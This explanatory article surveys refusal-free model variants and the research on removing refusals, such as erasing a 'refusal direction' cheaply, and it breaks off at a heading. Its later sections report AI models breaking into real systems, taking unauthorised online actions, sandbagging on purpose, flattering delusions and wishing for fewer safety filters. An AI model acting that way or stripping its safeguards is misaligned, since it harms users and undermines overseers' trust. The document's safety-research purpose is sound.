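# Why AI developers release or withhold models that do not refuse

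## What a refusal-free variant is and what a developer can do with one

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into someone else's computer. A refusal-free variant is a version of a model that refuses much less often or not at all, sometimes on every subject and sometimes on just one, such as computer security. Few of these variants comply with everything, so the name is a little too strong.

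Developers keep some variants inside their laboratories for testing and sell others to customers they have checked. They also publish models that outsiders then alter. All of this is possible because developers add refusal late in an assistant's training, and it makes up a small part of that training.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a very large body of text. The model predicts the next word-piece, and a program checks the prediction and slightly adjusts the weights (the numbers that make up the model) to improve later predictions. After trillions of word-pieces, the result is a base model. It already has most of the knowledge the finished model will have, but developers have not yet trained it to hold a conversation, help users or refuse requests. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

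Many developers say little about the later training steps. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes its data and intermediate versions, which makes its models useful for studying how refusal appears during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps after the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns to favour the better of two answers, and in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a program scores them. For the larger of the two Olmo 3 sizes, base training took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine.

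Only a small part of those later steps concerns safety. The fine-tuning data for the smaller "Think" model, which reasons in writing before it answers, contained about 2.27 million prompts, about 90,000 of which (4 percent) came from safety collections. Preference tuning used about 12,000 safety prompts out of 200,000. The reinforcement learning data had no safety category.

That small portion had a large effect. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve versions of the smaller Olmo 3 on harmful requests from a test called SORRY-Bench, and used another model to judge whether each answer gave real help. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time. The Think version was down to 8.9 percent after fine-tuning and finished at 7.6 percent. The Instruct version, which answers directly, reached 3.0 percent after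 fine-tuning and then rose to 3.9 percent. Nearly all of the drop therefore came during fine-tuning, the first step.

The other 61 percent of the base model's responses were not all refusals, because the judge looked only for substantive help and a base model can fail to help by drifting off topic. Training without the fine-tuning step does not always move the rate in the same direction. A version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on general tasks gave unsafe answers 55.7 percent of the time, while another that practised following precise instructions did so 10.3 percent of the time.

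What do the lessons in refusal look like? Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each safety-related request belongs to a category with a written policy. The researchers attach the policy to the request, tell a model to consult it, and record the reasoning and the answer. A second model throws out unsafe answers. The new model then trains on what is left, with the policy text taken away, so that it learns to behave as though it had read the policy. In the reinforcement learning that follows, two scoring models rate each answer between 0 and 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is the product:

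*r* = *h* × *s*

A clearly unsafe answer gets no credit, however useful it is, and a bare "I can't help with that" gets little because it is safe but useless.

OpenAI's earlier method rewarded the model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing, which made it oddly sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues show the older o3 model answering a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, then refusing a blunter request for the same information. The newer method also lets the model give a general answer that leaves out the details needed to act on it, so refusal in a current model can be partial or complete.

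A developer can make a variant that does not refuse by leaving out refusal training or by later training the model to stop refusing. Experiments suggest that the model keeps much of its ability.

### What else can stop a request

Trained refusal is one of several safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post about its GPT-6 Astra model, lists two others, classifiers and offline detection. A classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers and can block them regardless of what the model would do. Anthropic lists similar safeguards for Claude Fable 5, plus access controls. Customers also accept a usage policy, which cannot block anything by itself but gives the developer grounds to close an account.

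Developers combine several layers of safeguards because each one fails some of the time. When OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to get around its cybersecurity refusals, the model refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor.

Suppose a hospital's security analyst finds a suspicious file on a computer and asks an AI model to explain what it does. This is malware analysis, a routine defensive task. It is also dual-use, because understanding how a malicious program works can help attackers write one.

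Two analysts could send the same file and get different responses, because OpenAI treats accounts more strictly when it rates them as higher risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra itself to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged.

The classifier is the next check. Anthropic lists "malware reverse engineering", or working out what a malicious program does, among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow. It lists developing, modifying and even debugging malware as prohibited. A request that includes malicious code can look much like both. Anthropic also deliberately sets a safety margin that lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, and accepts that this blocks some harmless work. In the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals, Anthropic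 told ordinary users that malware analysis "may be interrupted by our safety classifiers".

The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) ran into this when it asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to analyse a real worm (a self-spreading malicious program) that targeted Claude Code. A classifier blocked the request, and the newsletter received a policy-violation notice with a link to Anthropic's scheme for verified users instead of the usual "I cannot help with that". When a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce malware, Anthropic can instead steer the model's answer by adding instructions to its prompt mid-conversation.

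If the analyst's file gets past the classifier, the model may still decline or describe the file only in general terms. If it answers in full, offline monitoring may later flag the conversation. The developer may then decide that a string of such requests breaks the usage policy and suspend the account, which is too late to stop the first answer but can prevent later ones.

A model's trained refusals and a separate, strict classifier can each block an analyst's request, so removing only one of them may achieve little.

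### Five kinds of model that people confuse

People use "uncensored", "unrestricted" and "without safeguards" loosely for at least five different things.

A **base model** has not been trained to refuse or to act as an assistant, so the analyst who pastes in the file might get back more code or a forum argument about it. Every developer that trains its own models from scratch has one, because it is an intermediate step in making the product.

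A **helpful-only model** is an assistant trained to comply with every request. It would explain the file and just as readily try to write a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards. Anthropic also gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training (its term for training against harmful answers), versions without it, or both.

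A **permissive model** refuses less in one field and keeps its other limits. A developer can train one separately or loosen the safeguards around an existing model. Anthropic took the second route with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1. Fable is for the general public, while Mythos is for vetted users and has some of the biology and cybersecurity safeguards relaxed. Mythos is not a helpful-only model, although Anthropic's system card at one point describes it as having "no safeguards". In the company's own tests, it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

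An **ordinary model with its classifiers switched off** keeps every refusal it learned in training and loses only the screening that the classifiers provided. In an account of its safeguards, Anthropic reported that it gave some users models without classifier restrictions on their output, after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and had sound information security. Such models are hard to distinguish clearly from permissive models, and Mythos is a borderline case.

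An **uncensored copy** is an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download, that a third party has altered so that it rarely refuses. Some of these copies are labeled "abliterated", after a technique that suppresses refusal by editing the weights directly. The original developer may not know the copy exists and cannot see what anyone does with it.

### Hosted access, weights and the four choices

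Almost every layer in the analyst's story depends on the developer running the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and customers send requests and receive answers. The developer can screen those requests and answers, keep records, change the model quickly or cut a customer off.

Someone who has a model's weights can run it without an account that the developer could suspend, and without a classifier unless they install one. The model keeps its trained refusals, but the user can alter them. Latif and colleagues designed a way to make small open models safer with this in mind. They included a safety instruction during training and removed it for the tests, because nobody can count on users of open models to include one.

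A developer that is thinking about a refusal-free variant has four choices.

| Choice | Who can use the variant | Who can monitor its use | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make none | Nobody | Nobody needs to | There is none to withdraw |
| Keep it internal | Staff and invited testers | The developer | Yes |
| Offer it to vetted users | Customers who pass the checks | The developer, sometimes through a cloud partner | Yes, but not the answers already given |
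| Publish its weights | Anyone with the hardware | Only whoever runs the copy | No |

Making no refusal-free variant, the option in the table's first row, is less safe than it looks. A developer that chooses it may still publish the weights of its ordinary model, and a third party can then use them to produce an uncensored copy. An internal variant is also not quite as contained as it appears in the table, because the developer controls it only as long as nobody steals the weights and the laboratory monitors its own staff and tests.

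Offering a variant to vetted users takes the most administration. Under the rules on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page as of early December 2026, the hospital analyst would apply for Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers, which covers malware analysis. Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations must supply their legal name and registration number. By default, Anthropic retains data from the program to look for misuse, but organisations with an existing exemption can use the models internally without retention. The usage policy still applies in full, and every tier prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approved users may still meet some refusals and blocks, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access at any time. OpenAI also runs a graded scheme.

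Access can depend on monitoring. Anthropic said in October that most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude and other models, could not join the program because Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

Publishing a model's weights is the only choice a developer cannot reverse. The developer can take down the download page and forbid certain uses in the licence, but existing copies will keep working. A company that rents out a published model can choose to monitor its own customers, but there is little other supervision of open weights.

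Six incentives affect the choice. Revenue matters because professionals whose work is often interrupted by refusals may pay for a model that refuses less. Competition matters because those customers can switch to a rival or download a free model. The research value lies mostly in testing, because when a model refuses a dangerous task, testers can't tell whether it could have done it. Misuse is the obvious risk, since a variant that helps a malware analyst may also help the malware's author. A developer's reputation can suffer from a scandal over a model's output, and also from pointless refusals. Developers also face legal exposure through lawsuits, regulators and contracts.

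## Experiments that separate refusal from capability

If removing refusal damaged a model's other abilities, developers would have little reason to want a version without it. Researchers have tested whether it does, mostly on open-weight models, because anyone can read and change their internal numbers. In most of these experiments, refusal was easy to remove and the models lost little that the tests could detect.

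### What a direction in a model is

As a model reads a text, it turns each word-piece into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer until it can predict what comes next. A list of two numbers describes an arrow on a sheet of paper. A list of 5,120 numbers, the length that one mid-sized Qwen model uses, describes an arrow in a space nobody can picture, but such arrows still have lengths and angles between them.

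Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. Suppose a researcher records the activations for a hundred cheerful sentences and a hundred gloomy ones, then averages each group. The arrow from the cheerful average to the gloomy one points, more or less, in the direction of gloom. If **r** is an arrow of length one in that direction and **x** is the activations for a new sentence, the dot product gives the amount of gloom in it:

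*a* = **r** · **x**

Researchers can raise *a*, or set it to zero and leave the rest of **x** alone, and then see what the model writes. If the writing changes in the expected way, the direction helps to cause the behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it. Researchers mean this when they say a behaviour corresponds to a direction.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a direction in 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model, they compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and picked out one direction that separated the two.

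They then tested whether the models need this direction to refuse by erasing it and giving each model 100 harmful requests. The unaltered models refused nearly all of these requests. Without the direction, the models refused less often and produced unsafe answers.

The researchers also tested whether the direction could cause a refusal by itself by adding it while the models processed harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one Gemma model had listed flexibility and less back pain. With the direction added, it refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

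A separate set of 159 harmful requests gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Another model judged whether each answer supplied the harmful content. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model supplied it 7.0 percent of the time before the change and 79.2 percent after, and the 72-billion-weight version went from 8.5 to 78.0 percent. Llama 2 changed much less, with its largest version going from 0 to 4.4 percent.

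That low figure depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of a conversation. Llama 2's default system prompt includes explicit safety guidelines, and without it the altered model supplied harmful content 62.9 percent of the time. The guidelines may not be the whole explanation, because in further tests the wording of the prompt did not seem to account for the difference between Llama 2 and Qwen. Anyone who runs an open-weight model also chooses its system prompt, so 62.9 percent is the better guide to what happens after a developer publishes the weights.

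### What the altered models lost

Arditi and colleagues gave the original and altered models the same general tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA asks questions to which the popular answer is wrong. These are the scores, in percent, for the largest model in each family:

| Model | MMLU, before and after | GSM8K, before and after | TruthfulQA, before and after |
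|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

The largest MMLU loss in the table is 1.4 points. Some of the mathematics scores rose, probably because of noise. Of the 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had changes on the general tests too large to attribute to chance.

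TruthfulQA is the exception, because scores on it fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse. That overlap plausibly explains the drop, but it doesn't show what the altered models had lost. They may have become more willing to go along with a false premise.

Some of the loss comes from removing refusal imprecisely. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that stop refusals while changing harmless answers as little as possible. One Gemma 2 model scored 61.1 percent on TruthfulQA unaltered, 52.8 percent with the older kind of direction erased, and 56.7 percent with the new kind erased. Across seven models, the more precise method reduced the loss by 40 percent on average.

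The copies that people download may be cruder. One altered version of Qwen3.5-27B had about 216,000 downloads when a tester compared it with the original in 2026. It scored 83.8 percent on MMLU, compared with 84.4 for the original. On TruthfulQA, its score fell from 40.3 to 34.5 percent under one scoring rule and from 58.3 to 51.4 under another. The copy's maker describes it as a crude proof of concept, so a more careful edit might have lowered the scores less.

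Retraining a model to comply can do more damage than erasing a direction. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared the two on Llama 3 models and had another model rate their answers to harmless trivia questions. Retraining typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while erasing the direction made little difference. The retrained models' multiple-choice scores barely moved, so a developer that relied on those alone would have missed the damage. (Helpful-only training inside laboratories has side effects of its own.)

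All of these tests ask short questions. Trivia and multiple-choice exams are poor evidence of whether a model can still do long tasks, which matters to a security customer who wants it to analyze a malicious program for an hour.

### One direction or many

Taking out a car's battery stops the car, and so does taking out its fuel pump. Neither experiment shows that the part is the only one that matters, and the same is true of erasing a direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found many other directions that control refusal. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, these directions filled a cone, which is the set of arrows that a few basic arrows **b** can make when added together in any positive amounts:

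**r** = λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂ + … + λₙ**b**ₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero

A cone with two basic arrows is the wedge between them, and every arrow in that wedge affects refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five basic arrows, although the weakest arrows in a cone worked less well as the number of basic arrows grew.

Two directions at right angles can still belong to one mechanism, because later layers mix the activations. When the researchers erased one direction, the amount of the other often changed too. They therefore set a stricter test, in which erasing either direction must leave the amount of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly passed, and erasing any one of them still made models comply more often. In a small Gemma model, erasing four or more together worked better than erasing the original direction.

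The phrase "a single direction" was therefore too strong. This changes little for anyone who wants to remove refusals, because one direction was already enough to remove most of them. It is a bigger problem for a developer hoping to protect a model by guarding that one direction.

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. A question may lack necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, or assume that the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal in three models. They measured the angle between the categories' directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0.

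These directions were clearly different but had almost the same effect. Pushing a model along any of them made it refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

This is a problem for a developer that wants a permissive model for one field, because turning down a "computer security" direction would probably loosen refusals on other subjects too. A product such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to vetted security customers, needs a more selective change than adjusting a single direction seems able to provide.

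Erasing the direction for safety refusals left some other refusals in place. Refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, and needless refusals of harmless ones fell towards zero. But models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the time in the categories for unclear, incomplete or impossible requests. When Joad and colleagues erased a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories, refusals fell in all of them.

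The overlap between "I won't" and "I don't know" is larger when the requests are otherwise alike. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 matched sets of four prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In one set, a prompt might ask for a nonexistent person's phone number and another for a real person's private number, and each has a harmless counterpart that the model should answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

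A detector trained only on safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. But one trained only on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. The signals that distinguish the reasons for refusing appeared mostly in the final layers. Son and colleagues therefore describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that a shared mechanism starts the refusal and later layers specify the reason.

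If they are right, removing safety refusals could also make a model less likely to answer "I don't know", which would fit the losses on TruthfulQA. The evidence is indirect because they tested adding a direction, not erasing one. Some refusals remained in the experiment by Joad and colleagues, which suggests that any such damage is partial.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues noted that what they called the "refusal direction" might instead represent something like "harm" or "danger", in which case erasing it would leave a model unable to tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one.

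Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. A model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the user's request, but by whether the model was about to refuse a few formatting markers later, just before the answer began.

To check that harmfulness and refusal were different signals, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and asked the model whether each could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse harmless requests in ordinary conversation.

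One reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is hardly a refusal. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing the words that models use to refuse. They also found that harmfulness directions vary by type of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This fits the evidence that refusal is hard to reduce in one field alone.

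The harm signal remained largely unchanged after Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions. They used it to build a detector, which caught 75 percent of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language on one Qwen model, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. A developer could, in principle, host a variant that doesn't refuse and still use its internal signals to flag conversations for review, but someone running a downloaded copy would have no reason to turn on such a detector.

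Developers might also try to link the two signals. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that does this to make refusals harder to bypass with clever prompts, without sacrificing general ability. Someone with the weights could still try to remove the link with further training.

### How the safety gap grows with model size

If removing refusals leaves knowledge in place, a more knowledgeable model should become more dangerous when it loses them. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this on Llama 3 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They estimated what they call effective dangerous capability (*E*) by multiplying two scores:

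*E* = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Its questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous biology questions that the model answers. The safety gap is *E* after safeguards are removed minus *E* before.

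Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy, which rose from about 55 percent in the smallest model to about 85 percent in the largest. But it raised the share of dangerous questions the models answered from typically under 5 percent to as much as 95 percent.

A rough calculation shows that model size affects *E* much more when models rarely refuse. At 5 percent compliance, *E* is about 0.03 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest, so the two look equally safe. At 95 percent, it is about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. The measured scores followed this pattern, with *E* below 0.05 for most of the original models, whatever their size, and rising with size once the safeguards were gone. The original 70-billion-weight model was an exception because it already complied much more often than the others.

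A developer that tests only the finished, refusing model could therefore conclude that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, even though the version outsiders can make from it is considerably more dangerous. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with safeguards removed.

Multiplying the scores assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and it may not be. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the multiple-choice test, so the smallest Llama's 55 percent may reflect little real knowledge. The growth with model size is more convincing, especially because the Qwen 2.5 family showed the same pattern. But two families are a small sample, and neither score measures whether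 a model could help someone do laboratory work.

### Models that never learned the dangerous material

Removing refusals exposes only what a model has learned, so a developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on the full data and others on data without documents related to biological threats.

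The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which eliminated 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage. In the final stage, a less strict version used a classifier to restore harmless documents, which lowered the share removed from 9.36 percent to 4.96 percent. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a hard version of the biology test, in which they could not compare the possible answers. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They had not trained any of these models to refuse, so the filtered ones were safer only because they lacked knowledge.

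They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million word-pieces of biology text of the kind the filter was meant to exclude, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training much better than models with safeguards added after the main training. Earlier researchers had generally undone such safeguards within several hundred steps. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of them, circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

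Filtering did not stop models from answering well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web could presumably do the same, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the material unaided. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, but every defence failed when the researchers combined further training with supplied text.

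Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and some of their models became easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude, or try to help with a crime, without special knowledge. Computer security probably falls in between, because much of what a model needs to analyse malware is ordinary programming knowledge, which no developer would want to filter out.

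It is also unclear how well these results apply to the best current models. The test models were small, and the researchers stopped training them when they scored about 50 percent on the standard biology test, far below the largest Llama 3 model's score. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related biology.

Filtering can also make a model less useful to legitimate users. One sample question in the biology test is which viral vector can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene-therapy researcher might well ask that, and the filter is meant to produce a model that can't answer it. The claim that the model loses no ability applies to subjects outside biology. When the researchers chose questions to represent harmless biology, they left out virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with what they wanted to remove.

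Turning off refusals for a verified biologist doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. As a partial remedy for hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users access to a separate database of the sensitive material. The developer would then need only one model and could withdraw the database at any time.

### The price of a second version

Arditi and colleagues estimated that removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing, and their method needed no examples of harmful answers. Dombrowski and colleagues used retraining, which needed only 51 such examples. A developer can get a model that does not refuse even more simply, by keeping a copy from before refusal training or by changing the last stages of training.

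When refusal is all that keeps users from getting what a model knows, a developer can make a second version that does not refuse, for its own testers or for paying customers, at little extra cost. But if the developer publishes the weights, it has in effect published that second version too, because someone else can make it for a few dollars.

Filtering makes the outsider's job more expensive. The longest attempts by O'Brien and colleagues to restore the filtered knowledge took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, but good training text is hard to find. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for building the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity test and its accompanying datasets, and suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. The developer still has the documents it filtered out, so it could probably train a knowledgeable version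 for vetted biologists more cheaply than an outsider could rebuild one from the published weights.

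## Helpful-only models kept inside the laboratories

Developers earn nothing directly from helpful-only models, since almost nobody outside the laboratory may use them. Laboratories make them because a second version of a model costs little to produce and because some work, mostly testing, is very hard to do with a model that keeps refusing requests. Helpful-only models can also help build the safeguards that ordinary users encounter.

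### Measuring what refusals hide

While training Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, Anthropic tested a series of snapshots, or copies of the model saved at different points. Some had ordinary safety training, several were helpful-only, and one was the version it planned to release. Some snapshots did better on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and others on cybersecurity or working alone. Anthropic counted the highest score that any of them reached, so a worrying result from a helpful-only snapshot would count in its assessment of the model even if the release version had refused the task.

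One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can run an online influence campaign by itself. The finished version of Claude Opus 5 refused to take part. The helpful-only version took part, and in July 2026 Anthropic reported that it remained well below the level needed for an autonomous operation. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called this result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people, though the result was still more informative than a refusal.

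Trials with human participants also need models without safeguards. In one, Anthropic gave people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, and another group had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the control group an average score of 25 percent and the group with Claude Opus 4 an average of 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the ratio was 1.7. Both ratios were below 2.8, the threshold Anthropic had set for stricter protections, and everyone who used Opus 4 made critical errors. The company applied the stricter protections to Opus 4 anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. A trial using versions that refused would probably not have shown the difference between the two models.

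A model that doesn't refuse may still sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this. The company drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only snapshot, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

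### Filters, policies and research

A classifier learns from examples of the text it should block, which an ordinary model refuses to write. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, list producing these examples among the main uses of helpful-only models. They also suggest comparing an ordinary model with its helpful-only version during red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. If both answer a harmful request in much the same way, the ordinary model's safety training has failed on that request.

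Researchers also use these models as experimental controls. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that OpenAI made by filtering safety-related questions and refusals out of the later training data and then rewarding the model for answering every query. The researchers used it to test whether safety training makes a model more or less resistant to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. When they trained the helpful-only model and an ordinary one on the same kind of incorrect data, both became badly misaligned to a similar degree.

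Before that extra training, the helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7 percent on the misalignment test. Its misaligned answers came from a few narrow areas and included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. OpenAI found no general misalignment, so a laboratory can evidently make a helpful-only model without causing it. But even one such answer to a real person would seriously damage a company selling the model.

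Laboratories may also want helpful-only models for AI research. An ordinary assistant may refuse to help train another model with different values. A developer could also start with a helpful-only model and add only the refusals that a particular customer needs, provided the model follows the custom policy. Most of the helpful-only models that researchers have tested do not follow such policies.

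### What outside testers receive

Besides versions without harmlessness training, outside testers sometimes run models with one set of safeguards turned off. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Claude Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately gave it access to the live internet. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions there, which the institute reported on 4 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A model without cybersecurity safeguards may still refuse requests on other subjects, so it is not necessarily helpful-only.

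Five days earlier, Anthropic had reported three cases in which Claude models, also running without cyber safeguards for testing, broke into real computer systems. The models were online by mistake, because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) counts 141,006 occasions on which a model had unintended internet access. It says Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old tests after one of OpenAI's own July tests had reached the company Hugging Face.

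When testers turn off a model's cyber safeguards, they rely on the test environment to contain it. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners who run pre-release models this way, and has hardened its own test environments. It believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the three break-ins. Isolation would not have suited the test in the British incident, because the testers wanted the model online. Sealing the network makes a test safer but less like the conditions in which an attacker would use the model.

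### What else changes when a model always complies

Until recently, researchers had published little on how helpful-only models behave beyond complying with requests. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-only Fine-tuning* (June 2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, examined five such models. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx-32B, which is Zhao and Dong's version of an open-weight Qwen model, and an "abliterated" copy of a newer Qwen model.

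The researchers began with eight questions that earlier work had used to detect emergent misalignment. Jinx often gave badly misaligned answers. It suggested dangerous or criminal acts, wrote of wanting world domination, and sometimes cited instructions to "ignore human laws and values" that nobody had given it. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and these mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions or safety filters so that it could help users better. Training that rewards a model for never refusing could easily produce this wish, which would be unwelcome in a very capable model. Both models and the abliterated Qwen also showed some misalignment on several other tests.

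Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests even though it was supposed to be helpful-only, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did too. A laboratory that relied on such a model alone could underestimate what its product can do, so it has good reason to test several snapshots and use the best score.

When users asked Jinx or Sonnet 4.5 about a harmful answer it had just given, the model often disavowed it as inappropriate. The researchers take this to mean that the models had not learned helpful-only behaviour very deeply. The models had learned to comply, but still described their values much as ordinary assistants do.

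Sycophancy was more widespread. Jinx, the abliterated Qwen and the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 all supported users who expressed delusions. Training a model not to refuse harmful requests seems to have also made it less likely to question absurd statements.

Most of the models were also hard to steer. When the researchers told them in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests, they still helped with those requests, although they could follow other kinds of instruction. Developers therefore can't simply start from a helpful-only model and add a policy for each customer.

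Helpful-only models are used mainly to show what a model can do, so deliberate underperformance is a problem. Researchers gave models simple arithmetic along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal set in the system prompt. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it. The helpful-only version underperformed on purpose much more often, and in its written reasoning it put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The other helpful-only models did this less often than their ordinary counterparts or about as often.

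The Qwen models also showed that refusals can hide propaganda as well as ability. Their developer trained them not to answer questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. An unaltered Qwen3.5 refused such questions 21 percent of the time and gave pro-party answers 72.5 percent of the time. With its refusals removed, the abliterated copy gave pro-party answers 96.5 percent of the time. The combined rate of refusals and pro-party answers was 55 percent for Jinx and between 0 and 6.7 percent for the three helpful-only Claude models.

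### Where the faults come from and how far training repairs them

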